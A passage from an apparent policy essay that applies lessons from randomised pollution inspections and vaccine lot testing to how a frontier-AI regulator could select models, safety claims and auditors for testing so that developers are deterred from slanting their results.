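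The regulator had been targeting its ordinary inspections heavily at the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) explain that random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters who faced serious penalties.

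The regulator's information was still poor, so better monitoring could have improved its targeting. A random sample is one way to get better information, but the regulator has to use the results to revise its selection rule. If it only adds random visits, it may pay for many inspections that have little effect.

### Choosing what to test in frontier AI

Frontier AI differs from both cases because developers submit far fewer products, and a single mistake could do much more harm. Suppose shading would gain a developer $500 million on an important model, the penalty is $1 billion, and a test catches half of all shading. The regulator would then have to test every such model to deter shading. It therefore makes sense to test every new flagship model that could plausibly be near a dangerous threshold, and to use random selection mainly for updates and smaller models.

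A developer's good record should also count for less than a vaccine manufacturer's, because manufacturers try to make each lot the same as the last, while AI developers try to make each model more capable. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that the earlier checkpoint never completed, so reassuring test results for one version may be weak evidence about the next. NIBSC's attention to changes is more useful for AI than its attention to history. The regulator could require developers to report further training, new tools or large increases in computing budget, and treat each as a reason to consider another test.

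With few models to choose from, the regulator can choose claims at random within a submission. Suppose a developer makes 40 safety claims about a model. The regulator always tests the claim that would be most harmful if false. After the developer has committed to its results, the regulator also picks four of the other 39 at random. If five of those 39 were slanted, the random draw would have about a 44% chance of including at least one. The developer must not see the selection before it commits, or it could correct the chosen claims and leave the rest.

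The regulator could also check the auditors that developers hire, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, publish how often the results differed, and stop accepting work from auditors whose results were repeatedly too favourable. Scores vary by chance and with elicitation, so one disagreement shouldn't disqualify an auditor. These checks would work better if someone other than the developer chose the auditor, for the reason Duflo and colleagues give.

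Suppose an AI regulator receives 40 submissions a year, six of them for flagship models, and has time for ten full tests. It tests the six flagships and the two other submissions that look worst after reanalysis. It chooses the last two at random from the remaining 32, so each of those has about a 6% chance of being tested. If a full test catches shading half the time, a developer in this group who shades its results has about a 3% chance of getting caught. If shading gains the developer $50 million and the penalty is $1 billion, deterring it would require a 5% chance.

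Shorter tests might work better here. If a quick test takes a quarter of the time, the regulator can replace those two full tests with eight quick ones and check 25% of the group. Even if a quick test catches only 30% of shading, the developer's chance of getting caught rises to 7.5%. If it catches less than 20%, the quick tests would no longer deter shading either. UK AISI doesn't yet know the miss rate of its own quick tests, so a regulator using this approach should give some models both kinds of test to find out how much the quick ones miss.
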